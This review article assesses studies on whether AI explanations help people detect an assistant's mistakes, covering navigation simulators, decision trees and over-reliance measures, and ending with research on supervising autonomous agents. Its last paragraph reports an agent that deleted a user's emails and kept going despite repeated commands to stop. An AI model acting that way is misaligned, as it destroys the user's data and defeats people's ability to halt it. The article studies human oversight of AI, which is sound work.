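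Higher trust in an AI doesn't show that people are good at catching its mistakes, because they may trust it just as much when it is wrong. Over-reliance also doesn't always come from trust. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people may also over-rely on AI by mistake or because they don't want to be responsible for a decision.

Overall accuracy can also be misleading, because it can rise while people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 100 yes-or-no suggestions, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong, and a person accepts 80% of each kind. The person makes 62 correct decisions, 56 by accepting right suggestions and 6 by rejecting wrong ones. Now suppose that explanations lead the person to accept 90% of each kind. The total rises to 66, but the person catches only 3 of the AI's mistakes instead of 6. Researchers therefore have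 to count responses to right and wrong suggestions separately.

### An assistant that was sometimes wrong

Silva, Schrum and colleagues, with Gombolay as senior author, made this distinction in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of 286 people recruited online. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, such as what someone would probably prefer or do next, and a virtual assistant suggested an answer each time. Each participant saw one of seven types of explanation, or none.

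| Explanation | What it showed | Average explainability rating | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The second-likeliest answer and what would have to change to make it the likeliest | 177 | 64.7 |
| Case-based | Three similar scenarios with their answers | 172 | 66.2 |
| Templated language | A sentence citing the most relevant fact | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature importance | A relevance score for each fact | 167 | 61.8 |
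| Crowd-sourced | The percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true-or-false checks | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | Only the suggested answer | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability scores | A probability for each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

The researchers wrote the explanations by hand. The assistant was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions, and its explanations for those questions supported the wrong answers. It was right 70% of the time, counting the practice questions. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and their score so far.

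At the end, participants rated how explainable the assistant was on a 30-item questionnaire, with statements such as "I understood the agent's reasoning." People who gave higher ratings also tended to trust the assistant more (ρ = 0.56) and were slightly more accurate (ρ = 0.15), where ρ measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and also found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust.

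The type of explanation made no significant difference to people's trust, accuracy or speed, or to how often they accepted right or wrong advice. People who saw no explanation trusted the assistant about as much as those who saw one.

Silva and colleagues state that they did not investigate causation, yet they later write that "explainability significantly improves performance" on this kind of task. The correlation doesn't establish that, because the researchers randomly assigned which explanations people received, not how clear people found them. Participants also rated the explanations after seeing their scores, so those who had done well may have rated them more favorably. Careful readers may have understood both the explanations and the questions better. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in people's accuracy rankings. Comparing the randomly assigned groups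 is a fairer test, and it showed no significant benefit.

The researchers suggest that people who trusted the assistant more may have scored higher because it was usually right. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that people who rated the assistant as more explainable, and trusted it more, were no more likely to take its advice.

The paper warns in its section on societal impact that several types of explanation may increase reliance on an assistant even when it is wrong, and may lead experts to make more mistakes. This goes beyond the study's compliance result, since acceptance of advice hardly varied, and the participants were not experts. An appendix reports that people's stated agreement with wrong suggestions differed between some types of explanation, but the researchers left this out of their main results because it comes from a single questionnaire item.

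The data better support their narrower conclusion that making an assistant more explainable will not by itself reduce over-reliance. But with about 36 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference was at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

### The most popular explanation was not the most useful

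Someone who can predict what a machine will do has a better chance of stepping in before it goes wrong. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) tested how well 231 people could predict the actions of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Participants first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached the finish line or crashed. They then saw four short clips, and for each they chose what the car would do next and said how confident they were.

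Participants then answered the same four questions again with an explanation of the car's policy. Some got a decision tree, and others got the same rules as plain text, simplified text with indentation, or a computer program.

The main score compares the two rounds. Each answer counts as +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, multiplied by the person's confidence, which runs from 0.2 to 1. Someone who gives a wrong answer with 0.6 confidence in the first round and a right answer with 0.8 confidence in the second gains 1.4 points.

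People predicted the car's behavior best with the tree. In the second round, they got more questions right with it than with the plain text (p < 0.01) or the simplified text (p < 0.001), by an estimated margin of more than one question out of four. But they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05).

In both experiments, people's ratings did not match how much the tree helped them. In Minecraft, people rated the cobot with the tree higher, and one group also rated it higher for trust, although the tree did not help them build faster. In this experiment, they preferred text although the tree taught them more.

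The tree's advantage also varied with the reader's experience. People with little computing experience did relatively better with simplified text, compared with the tree or the program, than more experienced people did. Beginners may still have predicted better with the tree than with text. In Overcooked, people who were familiar with decision trees also did better.

Tambwekar and Gombolay warn that explanations unsuited to their readers can make AI less safe by creating "a false sense of security." They reason that people cannot use an explanation they don't understand to find out where a system might fail. This is plausible, but they argue it in the paper's introduction and did not test it in the experiment. Participants predicted what the car would do, not whether it was about to make a mistake, and the format of the explanation had no significant effect on trust.

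The crash video didn't significantly affect trust either, although people who saw it had a less favorable attitude toward the car. This may mean that the trust questionnaire doesn't measure anything that matters on a real road. The researchers suspect that the simulated car was too remote from real danger.

### Following directions from a faulty navigator

The group's most direct test of whether people catch mistakes used a driving simulator. Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues (2025) had people direct a self-driving car through a small city with hidden roadblocks. Their paper, *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, first appeared in March 2024 at the ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction.

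At each intersection, an assistant suggested a direction and explained why. About 30% of the time, it suggested the opposite of the best route. The explanation was a sentence, a decision tree, or a feature map, which highlights the parts of the camera image that supposedly mattered. In the first study, 30 people used each format for three trips.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | Less often with language than with feature maps (p = 0.002) |
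| Making mistakes in a row | Less often with trees than with language (p = 0.001) or feature maps (p < 0.001) |
| Time before deciding | Longer with trees than with language or feature maps (p < 0.001) |
| Preference | Language first, feature maps second, trees last (p < 0.001 for each comparison) |

People liked decision trees least and took longest to read them, but were less likely to follow one mistake with another when using them. The researchers think a tree makes it easier to see why the last decision was wrong. The extra reading time may also have made people more careful.

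These results compare ways of presenting a warning sign that participants already knew about. Before the study, the researchers told them that the assistant was malfunctioning whenever its explanation mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio, and that they should then do the opposite of what it recommended. For example, a malfunctioning assistant might recommend going straight because it had not rained the night before. Outside the laboratory, an assistant can give a sensible reason for a wrong turn, and users aren't told in advance which signs indicate a mistake.

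The study also had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations reduced over-reliance. Adding one would not have helped much, because the warning signs appeared only in the explanations, and people without explanations would have had little way to tell good advice from bad.

Some participants realized that a suggestion was wrong but followed it anyway, because it pointed toward the goal and they hoped it would be right this time. Others found it easier to memorize the correct explanations than to apply the rule. This may have made the language format look more effective than it was, since it had only six different sentences. The researchers raised the number to 47 for their second study.

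### Choosing an explanation for each person

If people differ, an assistant could choose an explanation format for each person. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) found in an early report on this project, *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, that some people had strong preferences that went against the average. But giving people the format they prefer may not help them avoid mistakes, so in the second navigation study, the researchers tried to balance the two aims.

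The system keeps two sets of probabilities for each person. One, d_P, reflects preferences, and gives a lower probability to formats that the person has said they don't want to see again. The other, d_T, reflects performance, and gives a lower probability to formats with which the person has taken more wrong turns. The system mixes them:

d_B = λ d_P + (1 − λ) d_T

It then picks the next format at random according to d_B. The weight λ depends on the risk of a mistake. A neural network predicts which way the person will turn. If it predicts the best turn, λ is the probability it gives to that turn. If it predicts a wrong turn, λ is 1 minus that probability.

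In an invented example, a person likes feature maps but makes mistakes with them. The network's confidence in its prediction is 80%, so λ is 0.8 when it predicts the best turn and 0.2 when it predicts a wrong one.

| Format | Preference, d_P | Performance, d_T | Mix if the network expects the best turn | Mix if it expects a wrong turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
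| Feature map | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Decision tree | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

For language, the first mix is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26. The person will probably see a feature map when a mistake looks unlikely, and a sentence or a tree when one looks likely.

Sixty people each tried the balanced system and one alternative. They accepted wrong advice less often with the balanced system than when the assistant followed only their preferences (p = 0.02) or chose formats at random (p = 0.03). They also took more direct routes with the balanced system than with the preference-only system (p = 0.04). People using the preference-only system more often said while driving that they wanted to see the same format again, but they did not rate that system significantly better afterward.

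The balanced system did not beat giving everyone language explanations or choosing formats only for performance. Silva and colleagues conclude that it will do no worse than the best single format in a new setting, so designers might not need to find out which format is best. This conclusion is too strong. Only 12 people compared the balanced system with language alone, and a group that small could easily miss a real difference. The system also has to know the best turn to count mistakes and set λ. It did in the simulator, but an assistant that reliably knew the best turn could always suggest it.

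### Other evidence on over-reliance

The results from Gombolay's group fit a larger body of research in which explanations add little to an AI's advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. People given an AI's advice and an explanation did about half a standard deviation better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given the advice alone. The gain over advice alone was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference, as in the 2022 study by Silva and colleagues.

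Haag measured overall accuracy, which can rise even if people get no better at spotting mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separately measured how often people accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. They asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007), but rejection of wrong advice did not change significantly (40.0% to 37.7%). People made more correct decisions mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

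Mishra and colleagues also tested a second kind of transparency, which showed separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. People accepted correct advice more often (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%; p = 0.04). Out of every 100 decisions, they accepted about 3.7 more good suggestions and 1.5 more bad ones. That trade is reasonable for buying a car, but not for decisions where one mistake could kill someone.

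The participants' main problem was relying on the AI too little. They rejected good advice about twice as often as bad advice, and would have done better by accepting everything. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept advice helps in that situation, but becomes dangerous if the AI gets worse or its mistakes become more serious.

Explanations may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not (48.8%). In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations seemed to be the most convincing type for people with no experience of AI, whether or not the AI was right. The researchers did not test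 this pattern statistically, but it is a reason to be cautious about choosing written explanations because people like them.

### Deciding when to stop an agent

In most of these experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made the decision. An agent that acts by itself keeps going unless someone steps in, so its supervisor has to notice a problem in time. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, studied how to prepare people to supervise such an agent. A driver may have no time to read an explanation of each decision, so the researchers showed people five recordings of a simulated car beforehand. The car drove well in three lanes of a highway and badly in the fourth.

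A program chose the recordings by scoring each set on how well another program could learn from it to predict what the car would do elsewhere. The 160 participants then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Those who had seen a high-scoring set chose better than those who had seen a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). This is encouraging because they had to work out the car's weakness for themselves, whereas participants in the navigation studies were taught the signs. But everyone saw recordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing examples is better than seeing none. Choosing between two paused scenes is also much easier than watching a moving car and recognizing when to take over.

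*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people reviewing the work of a software agent that operates a computer. When people reviewed a long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had important effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

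People may disagree about when to stop an agent even when they have plenty of time to decide. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people applied the same written criteria to the same record of a coding agent's work and showed minimal agreement on where someone should have intervened. This makes it harder to test whether an explanation helps people step in at the right moment, because there may be no agreed moment to compare with.

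Explanations cannot prevent some failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes among errors that nobody notices, errors that people notice but have no chance to prevent, and failed attempts to stop the agent. In one example of the last kind, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting the emails in a user's inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop. The user had already caught the mistake, so a better explanation would not have saved the emails.
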